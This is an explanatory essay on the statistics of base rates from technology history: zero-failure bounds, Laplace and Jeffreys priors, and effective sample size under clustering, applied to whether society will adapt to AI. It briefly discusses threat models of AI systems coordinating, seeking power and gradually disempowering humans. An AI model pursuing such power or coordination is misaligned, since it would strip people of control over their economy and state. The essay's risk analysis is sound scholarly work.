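# Small samples and non-independent cases in base rates from technology history

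## What is the argument from past technologies, and which cases does it count?

The argument from past technologies holds that society will probably adjust to artificial intelligence (AI), because societies adjusted to steam power, electricity and computing after each disrupted them. People usually offer it in reply to the worry that AI will do lasting damage, for instance by taking control of the economy and the state away from humans.

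Part of the argument is statistical. It draws confidence from past cases that all came out the same way, so its strength depends on how many cases there are and how much new information each one adds. This is hard to judge in the history of technology because the cases are connected. Steam engines pulled trains, and electronic computers depended on electricity. Two dozen such cases may provide much less information than two dozen unrelated ones.

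Call the spread of one major technology through society, together with society's adjustment to it, a *transition*. The argument then looks like this:

1. Past transitions disrupted work, politics and daily life.
2. Societies adapted each time, and people in general kept their influence over the economy and the state.
3. AI is another transition of the same kind.
4. So society will probably adapt to AI.

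The premises don't entail the conclusion, because a bad outcome can follow any run of good ones. A defender can still claim that the record makes a bad outcome unlikely, which raises the question of how unlikely.

### Who argues this way, and how much do they count?

*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) states the argument about as plainly as any source. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank in Washington. ITIF expects AI's risks to be manageable for the foreseeable future, as those of every important technology have been, through "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements". As evidence, it cites the last two hundred years, in which it sees no widespread job losses, instability or loss of human worth as a result of technology. It counts only "a half dozen or so" major technologies in modern times, including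 electricity, fossil fuels, telecommunications and digital computing. ITIF grants that this record would be much less reassuring if AI really were a technology like none before. Most of the essay therefore argues that AI continues ninety years of computing, and rather little of it examines the record itself.

An IMF article (2025) makes a narrower point about the same two centuries, which is that waves of new technology have not produced ever-rising unemployment. If they had, few workers would still have jobs. This is a fair observation about employment, but a society could keep everyone employed and still take away their political voice.

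Masoud Makrehchi, a computer engineer, uses a broader set of cases. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that disruptive shifts "eventually became governable through new norms and institutions". Two of the seven, the Black Death and the exchange of crops, animals and diseases after 1492, are not technologies. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be predictable but still sees a small chance of something far worse. This is a sensible reading, because seven cases can show what usually happens but are poor evidence about rare outcomes.

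The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counts more carefully than any of these, but he counts disasters rather than technologies. His *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He finds 11 since 1500, or about 2% per year, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. He argues that because none of the many technologies in human history has caused a catastrophe in this sense, the mere presence of a new technology cannot raise the risk far above its usual level. He does not say how many technologies he has in mind. He thinks it is more useful to ask which technologies share properties with the things that did cause catastrophes, and on this basis he finds AI worrying, because it can copy itself, it adapts quickly, and AI systems may coordinate and seek power.

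The best-known argument for treating AI like earlier technologies relies on a mechanism and hardly counts past cases at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI alongside electricity and the internet and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They expect this because several steps lie between a new capability and a changed society, and each step can only happen so fast. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give an example for every step: researchers develop a language model, a company builds a code editor on top of it, individuals begin to make simple apps with the editor, and eventually society adapts to extremely personalised software. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two add that risks arise more when people deploy AI than when developers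 create it, which gives institutions many places to step in. To show how slowly organisations can move, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. They argue separately that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor present slow adoption as a lesson from past technological revolutions, but they do not tally good outcomes. They deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and putting AI in the normal group, and their earlier essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* dismisses numerical estimates of AI catastrophe as "pseudo-quantification". It would therefore be unfair to attribute a base rate to them. Still, a lesson drawn from a few overlapping revolutions has some of the same weakness as a tally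 of them. Unlike with a tally, one can also check the mechanism directly by watching how fast AI spreads now.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), reject the premise that AI is another transition like earlier ones. Kulveit and his co-authors do not dispute that technological disruption has usually left people better off, but they think it did so because economies and states needed human participation, a need that AI could remove. They fear what they call gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step and effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

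### Base rates, with a household for an example

Suppose a woman wants to know how often homes in her town lose power in winter, and she asks 24 residents whether theirs did last year. The homes in the town are her *reference class*, the set of past cases she estimates from. The share of them that lost power is the *base rate*, her starting estimate for any home she knows nothing else about. Her *sample size* is 24, the number of residents she asked.

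Then she finds out that the 24 residents are 12 couples. Each couple shares a home, so the second answer in every pair repeats the first, and she has learned about only 12 homes. If she had asked how they plan to vote, the problem would be smaller, because couples often vote alike but not always. The second answer would then add some information, but less than a stranger's would.

Statisticians call cases *independent* when knowing the outcome of one doesn't help you predict the outcome of another once you know the underlying rate. The condition about the rate matters. As long as the woman doesn't know how often homes in the town lose power, every answer gives her a little information about every home, because it shifts her estimate of the rate. If the power company tells her that the true rate is 10%, an answer from across town no longer helps her guess about one particular house, but an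 answer from someone who lives in that house still settles the matter.

For technologies, the underlying rate is the chance that a transition of this kind turns out badly. If the railway went well for the same reasons as the steam engine, the two provide less evidence about that rate than two independent cases would.

The choice of reference class can matter even more than the size of the sample. In *AI Reference Classes*, Zachary Freitas-Groff (2023) tried different classes, and different ways of combining them, to get a starting estimate of the chance that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For the chance that such AI comes to control the resources that humans control today, they ranged from 5% to 60%. A claim that history gives a low base rate therefore depends heavily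 on which historical cases are counted.

### The list of 24

A natural reference class for AI is the *general-purpose technology*, the economists' term for a technology that people use across much of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up the longest well-known list of them in their book *Economic Transformations* (2005). It has 24 entries, which fall into four periods by date:

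| Period | Technologies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neolithic | domestication of plants (9000–8000 BC), domestication of animals (8500–7500 BC), smelting of ore (8000–7000 BC) | 3 |
| Ancient | wheel (4000–3000 BC), writing (3400–3200 BC), bronze (2800 BC), iron (1200 BC) | 4 |
| Medieval and early modern | water wheel (early Middle Ages), three-masted sailing ship (15th century), printing (16th century) | 3 |
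| Steam onwards | steam engine and factory system (late 18th century); railway and iron steamship (mid-19th century); internal combustion engine and electricity (late 19th century); motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet and biotechnology (20th century); nanotechnology (21st century) | 14 |

The 24 technologies do not include AI, which is the case to predict, although some versions of the list add both AI and money. The list covers about 11,000 years, but 14 of the 24 technologies date from the last 250 years.

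The number 24 is not very solid, and the three economists are open about this. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, lists six characteristics of a general-purpose technology. It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies. It makes many further inventions possible, and some of those transform the economy, and often politics and society too. It has no close substitutes, it has a wide range of applications, and it starts out crude and grows more complex. Most of these characteristics are matters of degree, so there will always be technologies that almost qualify. The computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but nobody can name the year it began to qualify. Other scholars use a stricter definition, which only two or three technologies since the industrial revolution meet: steam,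 electrification and, with more dispute, information technology.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr had similar doubts about particular entries. In his review of the book, Mokyr (2006) asked why the list includes the wheel but not the pulley, the lever or the ball-bearing, and whether "factory production" is a technique at all. He called such squabbles inevitable and thought the use of the categories mattered more than their definitions. That is reasonable for an economist studying growth, but anyone calculating a base rate from the list has to divide by the number of cases, which depends on how these disputes are settled.

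Bekar and colleagues prefer a broad class partly because they want to study how several general-purpose technologies interact when they overlap, so a statistician who uses their list as a sample gets cases that are not independent. Because the reference class is limited to general-purpose technologies, the list of 24 also omits nuclear weapons and nuclear power, although nuclear weapons are on Makrehchi's list and Steinhardt singles out large-scale nuclear war as the way in which technology could directly cause a catastrophe.

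Even so, the list of 24 is a good test case. It is public, its makers had no stake in the argument about AI, and it is several times longer than ITIF's or Makrehchi's. It would be hard to find a better list for arguing that the record is large.

### What counts as a failure

A base rate measures how often an outcome occurs, and the writers above count different outcomes (unemployment, governability, mass death). Here, *failure* means a transition that leaves people in general with a lasting loss of influence over their economy and state. This is close to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which disempowered humans can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". A clean record on this outcome would bear on their worry, unlike a clean record on unemployment.

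The definition is contestable, and "people in general" is its weakest part. The three-masted ship carried Europeans to the Americas, where whole peoples lost their land and self-government, many of them for good. By any standard those peoples would accept, that transition failed. It falls outside the definition only because the loss did not fall on humanity as a whole. Other writers make the same sort of choice less openly. Makrehchi describes the upheaval after 1492 as one that states and markets absorbed, which presents it from the side of those states and markets. Steinhardt notes that disease killed more people in the colonisation of the Americas than war did, but one could also attribute those deaths to the ships that brought the disease. *Economic Transformations* is not neutral here either. According to Mokyr, it has few qualms about being "Eurocentric" in its account of the rise of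 the West.

We can grant for the sake of argument that none of the 24 transitions failed, but this too is contestable, and not only because of the ship. The book dates nanotechnology to the twenty-first century, which had barely begun when the book came out, so that entry was more a forecast than a case. The internet and biotechnology are a few decades old, and nobody can yet say what lasting effect they will have on who holds power. A strict historian would remove several entries from the list because those transitions are unfinished.

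We can grant it anyway, because an observed base rate of 0 failures in 24 cases is the most favourable record the argument could have with that many cases. Any limits that apply to this record apply with more force to one with failures or gaps.

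## If no past transition failed, how high could the risk still be?

A record of 0 failures in 24 transitions gives an observed failure rate of zero, but the true rate can easily be higher. In the same way, someone who rolls a die five times has a 40% chance of seeing no six. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses cases like this, where people want the probability of something that could happen but so far hasn't. Its examples include a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatal accident.

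The 24 transitions aren't independent, but we will assume for now that they are, so that each one counts in full. This shows how much evidence the record could provide at best.

### The highest failure rate that fits the record

If each transition independently fails with probability p, the chance that n transitions all go well is (1 − p)^n. For 24 transitions, that chance is 79% if p is 1%, 29% if p is 5%, 8% if p is 10%, and 0.5% if p is 20%. A clean record would therefore be unsurprising at a failure rate of 1%, slightly surprising at 5%, and very unlikely at 20%.

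By convention, statisticians draw the line where the chance of such a good record drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which for n = 24 is 11.7%. This is the *95% upper bound*, the highest failure rate at which a record as good as the observed one would still occur at least 5% of the time.

You can estimate p without a calculator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule for more than 30 cases, though it notes that the rule is only slightly off at 20 (15% instead of 14%). For 24 transitions, the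 rule gives 12.5%.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They collected published series of appendix and gall bladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and calculated the upper bound on the risk in each. The bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%. By the rule of three, a bound of 12% corresponds to a series of about 25 patients, roughly the size of the list of 24 technologies. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to call an operation the method of choice based on one such study.

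The bound falls slowly as cases accumulate. Getting it below 1% would require 299 independent transitions without a failure, far more than history contains. The "half dozen or so" technologies that ITIF counts would give a bound of 39%.

The 95% figure means that if the true failure rate were above 11.7%, a record of this length with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 11.7%. Calculating that chance also requires an assumption about how plausible the different rates were before anyone looked at the record.

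### From a bound to an estimate

Bayesian statisticians describe those earlier judgments with a *prior*, a distribution that spreads belief over the possible failure rates. The simplest is the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible to begin with. One then reweights each rate by how probable it made the observed record, which is (1 − p)^n, and takes the average of the reweighted rates as the estimate for the next case:

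∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This result is due to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. For 24 transitions without a failure, it gives 1/26, or 3.8%.

A popular alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, which puts extra weight on rates near 0 and near 100%. It suits someone who suspects that transitions of this kind either almost always fail or almost never do. Both priors belong to the beta family, with density proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). After n cases without a failure, the estimate from any such prior is a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½, so its estimate is 1/(2n + 2). With n = 24, this is 1/50, or 2.0%.

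The figures in the table rise as the number of clean cases falls. The lower rows are relevant to readers who prefer a stricter definition of a general-purpose technology, or who give the list less weight because its cases are not independent.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Laplace estimate | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
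| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% | 20.0% | 12.5% |

The 96% or 98% estimated chance of success in the top row strongly supports the claim that society will *probably* adapt to the next technology, but not the claim that the risk is negligible. A 2% chance that people in general permanently lose influence over their economy and state is a large risk by most standards, and that estimate rests on generous assumptions about the record.

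### Why the prior matters so much

The Laplace estimate is nearly twice the Jeffreys estimate, although both come from the same record and statisticians use both priors to represent little or no prior information. Winkler and colleagues interpret a beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* as equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* cases. The uniform prior behind the Laplace estimate therefore adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the data, while the Jeffreys prior adds half of each. When the real data contain no failures, the imaginary ones are the only failures in the calculation, so adding twice as many nearly doubles the estimate.

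The choice of prior matters little once there are even a few failures. If 6 of the 24 transitions had failed, the uniform prior would give an estimated failure rate of 7/26 (26.9%) and the Jeffreys prior 6.5/25 (26.0%).

The choice of prior can change the estimate by more than a factor of two. Some statisticians also use a limiting prior with a = b = 0, which gives an estimate of exactly zero when there are no past failures. Winkler and colleagues show that after 20 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate ranges from nearly 0 to 13.3%, depending on which prior one picks between this limiting case and the uniform prior. They conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective. They also point out that all the symmetric priors put half of their weight on rates above 50%, which is absurd in most real problems. It is probably absurd here too, because few people who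 know any history would start out thinking there is an even chance that most major technologies end in lasting disempowerment.

Winkler and colleagues recommend choosing a prior that reflects what one knows. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's paper about a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors inject to make X-ray images clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. If one instead starts from the old agent's risk and is 95% sure that the new one is at most five times as dangerous, the estimate falls to 0.022% after the 167 patients.

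Radiologists could base their prior on the old agent. Major technologies have no older, better-studied class of transitions to start from, so people bring very different priors, and a clean record does little to bring them together. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each hold a prior with the weight of ten past cases (the numbers are only an illustration). The optimist starts with a failure rate of 1%, so a = 0.1 and b = 9.9. The pessimist starts with 10%, so a = 1 and b = 9. After 24 transitions without a failure, the optimist's estimate is 0.1/34, about 0.3%, and the pessimist's is 1/34, about 2.9%. Both estimates have fallen by the same factor, so the pessimist's is still ten times the optimist's. The record is a good reason for the pessimist to lower their estimate, but not a reason to agree with the optimist.

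### Why the bound shouldn't stand in for the estimate

The upper bound of 11.7% is the highest risk of failure for the next transition that the data leave plausible. It is at least three times as high as either of the two conventional estimates, though people who want to be careful are often tempted to use it as their figure for the risk.

A high figure may not even be the cautious one. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. She was the first to test positive in an experimental programme that had screened about 13,000 babies, all of them correctly negative. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false alarm rate, which the rule of three puts at no more than 3 in 13,000. Treating that bound as the actual rate gives her a chance of just under 2%. Her father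 and his colleagues instead combined the data with what medical experts told them about the test, and got a false alarm rate of 1 in 14,000 and a chance of about 5%. Using the supposedly conservative bound would have made her parents less worried than they should have been.

Adding upper bounds also tends to overstate the total risk because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the pessimism in each bound adds up. Suppose a society could lose control of its economy in either of two unrelated ways, each with no failures in 24 past cases. Adding the two bounds gives 23%, but the risk would be that high only if both rates were at the edge of what is plausible.

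The bound is still useful for checking claims of certainty. It shows that history doesn't rule out a failure rate of 10%, but arguing that such a rate is likely requires other evidence.

### Ten inventions or ninety-one?

In 2023, Freitas-Groff applied the same formulas to a real list in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He asked how likely a threatening invention is to cause human extinction within ten years, given that none has so far. Extinction is a narrower outcome than failure as defined here, since people could lose all their influence and still survive.

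He began with a timeline of historic inventions from Wikipedia and picked out those for which he could tell a story about how they might have led to something like extinction. He then counted them in three ways. The first count took each invention separately. The second grouped them into fairly distinct categories, so that an invention that merely replaced an older one didn't count again. For the third, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used it to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed equally threatening. For each count he gave the Jeffreys estimate and a 99% upper bound, 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is the earlier bound with 1% in place of 5%.

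He states both formulas, so readers can easily calculate the number of cases from his results. An estimate of x implies n = 1/(2x) − 1.

| What counts as a case | Estimate | 99% upper bound | Implied number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of threatening inventions | 4.5% | 36.9% | about 10 |
| Single threatening invention | 0.5% | 4.9% | about 91 |
| Past technologies, estimated from today's share | 5.9% | 46.1% | about 7.5 |

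None of the cases ended in extinction. The highest estimate is more than ten times the lowest only because the definitions divide the same history into different numbers of cases.

Part of the gap exists because the two figures use different units. The 4.5% is a risk per category and the 0.5% a risk per invention, and there are about nine inventions to a category. Nine independent inventions at 0.5% each have a combined risk of nearly 5%, close to the figure for a category. So the two rows roughly agree about the past. They differ only when applied to AI, where the estimate depends on whether AI counts as a single invention or a whole category. AI looks more like a category to me than like, say, one new explosive, because the word covers so many different systems and uses.

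The choice of unit isn't entirely arbitrary, though, because the formulas require independent cases. Dividing the railway into locomotives, rails, signals and timetables would turn one case without failure into four and lower the bound, but it would add no information, since the signals' fate depends on the railway's. Freitas-Groff's categories are a rough attempt to find independent units.

He repeated the exercise with a fifty-year window, and the estimates rose slightly, to 5.0%, 0.6% and 6.3%. These correspond to about 9, 81 and 6.9 cases. The counts are presumably lower because the most recent inventions haven't existed for fifty years, so they can't yet count as safe for that long. Excluding such inventions would also shorten the list of 24.

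Freitas-Groff puts little trust in these numbers. He thinks the extinction estimates are too high and would treat them as something like upper limits, because his prior has an average of 50% and the calculation ignores everything else people know, such as the fact that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. A clean record is also less informative about extinction than about failure. Nobody could compile a record that includes a human extinction, so anyone around to read the record will find none in it, whereas people who had lost their influence over the state could still write down that it had happened.

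### What "confidence" means when the list is complete

Confidence levels come from sampling. A pollster who questions 1,000 voters can estimate how much the result would vary if she drew another 1,000 from the same electorate. The list of 24 isn't a sample in this sense. Historians may disagree about whether the pulley belongs on it, but the list wasn't drawn at random from a larger set of past general-purpose technologies, because no such set exists, and there is no other world history to sample.

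Berk, Western and Weiss (1995), in *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations*, call data like these an *apparent population*, meaning that the dataset contains all the data there are and nobody could collect more, even in principle. They observe that sociologists commonly apply statistical inference to such data anyway.

One response is to describe the past transitions without inferring a risk from them. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, consider a researcher who has data on the women currently living in a shelter for victims of abuse. If she only wants to plan for these women, she can describe them without any sampling error. But she then has no grounds for saying anything about women who come to the shelter next year. Similarly, one could report that 0% of the 24 transitions failed, with no margin of error. That would be correct, but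 the argument from past technologies needs a prediction about AI, which isn't one of the 24.

The usual reply is that each outcome was partly a matter of chance. Electricity could have gone worse if private monopolies had captured the state or if a dictator had been the first to control the grid. On this view, the 24 outcomes are the visible results of a process that could have produced others, and the failure rate is a property of that process. This seems to me a reasonable way to think about history. Most people believe that things could have gone differently, and anyone who learns from experience assumes that something stable lies behind the events they have seen.

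Berk and Freedman strongly criticize researchers who assume, without argument, that their cases are a random sample from everything a social process "could have produced". Nobody can examine that population, and Berk and Freedman remark that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They would want the researcher to specify the process, explain how it works, and show why its results should resemble random draws. Nobody has done this for the technologies on the list.

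Random draws would have to be independent, and Berk and Freedman use a simulation to show how much a modest departure from independence can matter. They imagine a probation officer who has a 50% chance of citing someone for a violation if he cited the previous person, and a 10% chance if he didn't. In a sample of 100 cases with 17 citations, the textbook formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 5.8. If the officer's decision instead depends on one of his last four cases, the standard error grows to 6.2 points. The correlation between consecutive cases drops to about 0.12, however, so a researcher would probably never notice the problem.

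A record with no failures is harder to interpret than one with a few, because if all 24 outcomes are good, we can't tell from them whether bad outcomes tend to come in runs. Any belief about how closely the transitions are connected has to come instead from what historians know about the technologies and the societies that adopted them.

The simple reading of the formulas also assumes that the failure rate stayed the same from the domestication of plants to the internet. This assumption matters less to the reply than it seems to. If the transitions are independent but have different failure rates, the chance of a clean record is at most what it would be if they all had the average rate, because the geometric mean of the success probabilities can't exceed their arithmetic mean. So if the *average* past failure rate were above 11.7%, the chance of a clean record would still be one in twenty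 or less, however much the rates varied.

However, we can infer little about any particular transition from an average. Suppose that 23 of the 24 transitions each had a 1% chance of failing and the remaining one had a 50% chance. The average risk is then about 3%, and the chance that none of them fails is about 40%. So a record with no failures, like ours, could include one transition that was as likely to fail as to succeed.

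The weak point in applying the figures to AI is the assumption that AI comes from the same process as the past technologies. *How does inference for next year's data differ* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, begins with a reader's question about two ways to justify statistics on a complete population. One is to imagine a random process behind the existing data. The other is to try to predict future cases, where the relevant uncertainty is how much things vary from year to year. For technologies, the first approach would concern how electricity might have turned out if history had run again, and the second concerns how much the risk differs from one technology to the next. A prediction about AI needs the second. A Bayesian who avoids talk of repeated samples still has to assume that AI belongs with the past cases, because Laplace's 1/26 is the chance of failure for a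 25th case *from the same process*.

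## How many independent cases are left when transitions cluster and overlap in time?

The upper bound of 11.7% and the Laplace estimate of 3.8% treat the 24 transitions as independent. Statisticians usually account for dependence by replacing the number of cases with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the dependent ones.

### The design effect

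We can score each transition 1 if it failed and 0 if it didn't, so that the average score is the observed failure rate. If each score has variance σ² and the n cases are independent, the average has variance σ²/n, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Suppose the cases come in *clusters* of m, and cases in the same cluster have similar outcomes because they share a period or a society. The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures this similarity, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical outcomes). The covariance between two cases is ρσ² if they are in the same cluster and zero otherwise.

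The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Each case contributes its own σ² and a covariance with each of the m − 1 other members of its cluster, so

Var(sum) = n × [σ² + (m − 1)ρσ²] = nσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. An average of n_e independent cases would have variance σ²/n_e. Setting the two equal gives

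n_e = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

This formula is from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Its denominator is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. For the woman who asked 12 couples about power cuts, m = 2 and ρ = 1, so the formula correctly counts her 24 answers as 12. If she had asked about voting and couples' votes had a correlation of 0.5, the 24 answers would have counted as 16.

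Geneticists use the same formula for relatives. Yang, Remmers and colleagues derive it in *Effective Sample Size* for studies that compare how common a gene variant is in patients and in healthy people. A pair of identical twins counts as one person. Ordinary siblings have a correlation of 0.5, so two count as 1.33 people, three as 1.5 and five as 1.67. Siblings in one family never count as more than two people, however many there are, because they all inherit from the same four parental copies of the gene.

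If the 24 transitions formed four equal clusters of six, n_e would be 12 at ρ = 0.2, 6.9 at ρ = 0.5 and 4.8 at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 1 it would be 4, the number of clusters.

A weak correlation within clusters can sharply reduce the effective sample size when the clusters are large. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe a study by the economist Brent Moulton of the earnings of 18,946 Americans in 49 states. Within a state, the unexplained parts of people's earnings had a correlation of only 0.032. But the sample averaged 387 people per state, so for any variable with a single value per state, such as a state law, the design effect was 13.3. The correct standard errors were 3.7 times those that ordinary software would report, as if the sample had shrunk to about 1,400 people.

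### One large modern cluster

The four periods on the list are far from equal. They hold 3, 4, 3 and 14 technologies. With ρ = 0.5, the variance of the sum is

σ² × [3 × 2 + 4 × 2.5 + 3 × 2 + 14 × 7.5] = 127σ²,

and the effective sample size is 24²/127, or 4.5. This compares with 6.9 for four equal clusters at the same correlation. The modern period alone accounts for 105 of the 127, because each of its technologies has 13 others to resemble.

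Cameron and Miller give Moulton's correction for unequal clusters, which adds the variance of the cluster sizes divided by their mean to the m − 1 in the design effect. For the list, where periods contain six technologies on average, this raises the term from 5 to 8.6. The average technology shares its period with 8.6 others because most technologies are in the crowded period.

Averaging only the ten earlier technologies, without the 14 modern ones, would give an effective sample size of 10²/22. This also rounds to 4.5 but is slightly larger than the figure for all 24. Adding everything from the steam engine to nanotechnology to a plain average therefore doesn't make it any more precise. The modern technologies do contain some information, but a plain average gives them 58% of the weight, far more than that information justifies.

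The best weighting counts each cluster by its effective number of independent cases, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of cases in the cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. The three earlier periods count as 1.5, 1.6 and 1.5 independent cases and the modern period as 1.9, for a total of 6.5. Because the 14 modern technologies are correlated, a fifteenth would add less than 0.01.

Keeping one technology per period and dropping the others would still be a mistake. Yang and colleagues show how much information this loses in a sample of 840 arthritis patients, 754 of whom belonged to 377 pairs of siblings. Many studies would keep one sibling from each pair, which leaves 463 people. Keeping everyone and counting each pair as 1.33 people gives 589. Keeping one technology per period would reduce the list to 4 cases instead of 6.5.

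### From fewer cases to a higher bound

Putting n_e into the formula for the upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), may give the wrong bound. Kish's formula is about the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all, and clustering need not affect both in the same way. For four clusters of six at ρ = 0.5, the substitution gives 35%, three times the bound for independent cases. Checking that figure requires a model of how the failures cluster.

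The *beta-binomial* model is the standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes. It works like this:

1. Each cluster has its own failure rate, which comes from a beta distribution with mean p. Some periods are dangerous and others are safe.
2. Within a cluster, transitions fail independently at that cluster's rate.
3. The correlation sets how much the clusters differ. If ρ is near 0, every cluster has a rate close to p. If ρ is near 1, almost every cluster has a rate close to 0 or close to 100%.

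The beta distribution's parameters a and b satisfy p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Setting ρ = 0.5 gives a = p and b = 1 − p.

The first transition in a cluster then fails with probability p. If it goes well, the cluster is more likely to be a safe one, so the chance that the next transition fails drops. By the same formula that turned a prior into an estimate, a/(a + b + n) after n clean cases, it drops to p/2, then to p/3, and so on. The chance that all six transitions in a cluster go well is

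(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)(1 − p/4)(1 − p/5)(1 − p/6).

The chance that all four clusters are clean is the fourth power of this single-cluster chance. Setting the result to 5% and solving numerically gives p = 28%, lower than the shortcut's 35%. The table gives results for other correlations, again using four clusters of six as an illustration.

| ρ | Effective sample size (Kish) | Bound from the shortcut | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
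|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 22% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 35% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 46% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% | 53% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic in between because the variance of an average depends heavily on the rare clusters in which nearly everything fails, while a record stops being clean at the first failure, however many others come with it. About 9 independent cases would give the same 28% bound as the clustered record, compared with the 7 that the shortcut gives. Effective sample size depends on the quantity it is calculated for, so the one for an average doesn't carry over exactly to the chance of a clean record.

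With the real periods, which contain 3, 4, 3 and 14 technologies, the model's bound at ρ = 0.5 is 30%. The shortcut gives 37% or 48%, depending on which of the two weightings is used.

Clustering also raises the estimate for the next case. With a uniform prior on p, the estimate is 3.8% for 24 independent transitions and about 9% for four clusters of six at ρ = 0.5. Because p is the average over all the periods that might occur, the 9% applies to a technology in a new period, not to another technology in a period that has already gone well.

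### Nobody can read the correlation off a clean record

All of this depends on ρ, which we can't estimate from the list. We would estimate it by comparing how often two transitions in the same period failed together with how often they would by chance. When nothing has failed, every score is zero, so the scores have no variance and the correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero).

Even with the model, a clean record alone can't show how correlated the cases are. If the failure rate is 10%, the chance of no failures in four clusters of six cases rises from 8% when the correlation ρ is 0 to 36% at ρ = 0.5 and 66% at ρ = 1. But if the failure rate is zero, a clean record is certain at any correlation, so the record fits very safe, independent cases at least as well as risky, closely connected ones.

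Banks have the same problem with their safest loans. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, looked for upper bounds on the default rate among borrowers none of whom had defaulted. For a group of 300 borrowers, independence gives a 95% bound of 0.99%. They then supposed that each borrower's assets depend partly on the state of the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck, and that a borrower defaults when the assets fall below a threshold. With a correlation of 12% between asset values, the bound rose to 2.78%, about what 106 independent borrowers would give. (The 12% isn't comparable with the ρ used here, which is a correlation between outcomes.)

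The paper's most useful result for technologies comes from adding more years of data. With five years of data and still no defaults, the bound for the same group fell from 2.78% to 0.37%. Five times as much data lowered the bound more than sevenfold because each new year brought new economic conditions, whereas an extra borrower in the same year would have faced the old ones. Similarly, a new historical period adds much more information than another technology from a period already on the list.

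Pluto and Tasche took the 12% from the international rules on bank capital. They set the correlation between the economic conditions of neighbouring years at 0.3 because they felt that defaults five years apart are nearly independent, and they call such choices "rather a matter of taste". Tasche later explained in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) that the correlations can be estimated reasonably well if the data cover enough years and include some defaults. Without such data, he sees no convincing reason to prefer one value to another. The choice greatly affects the estimated default probability. For 1,000 borrowers with a single default, the estimate from a uniform prior is 0.2% under independence, 1.7% at an asset correlation of 18%, and 2.7% at 24%.

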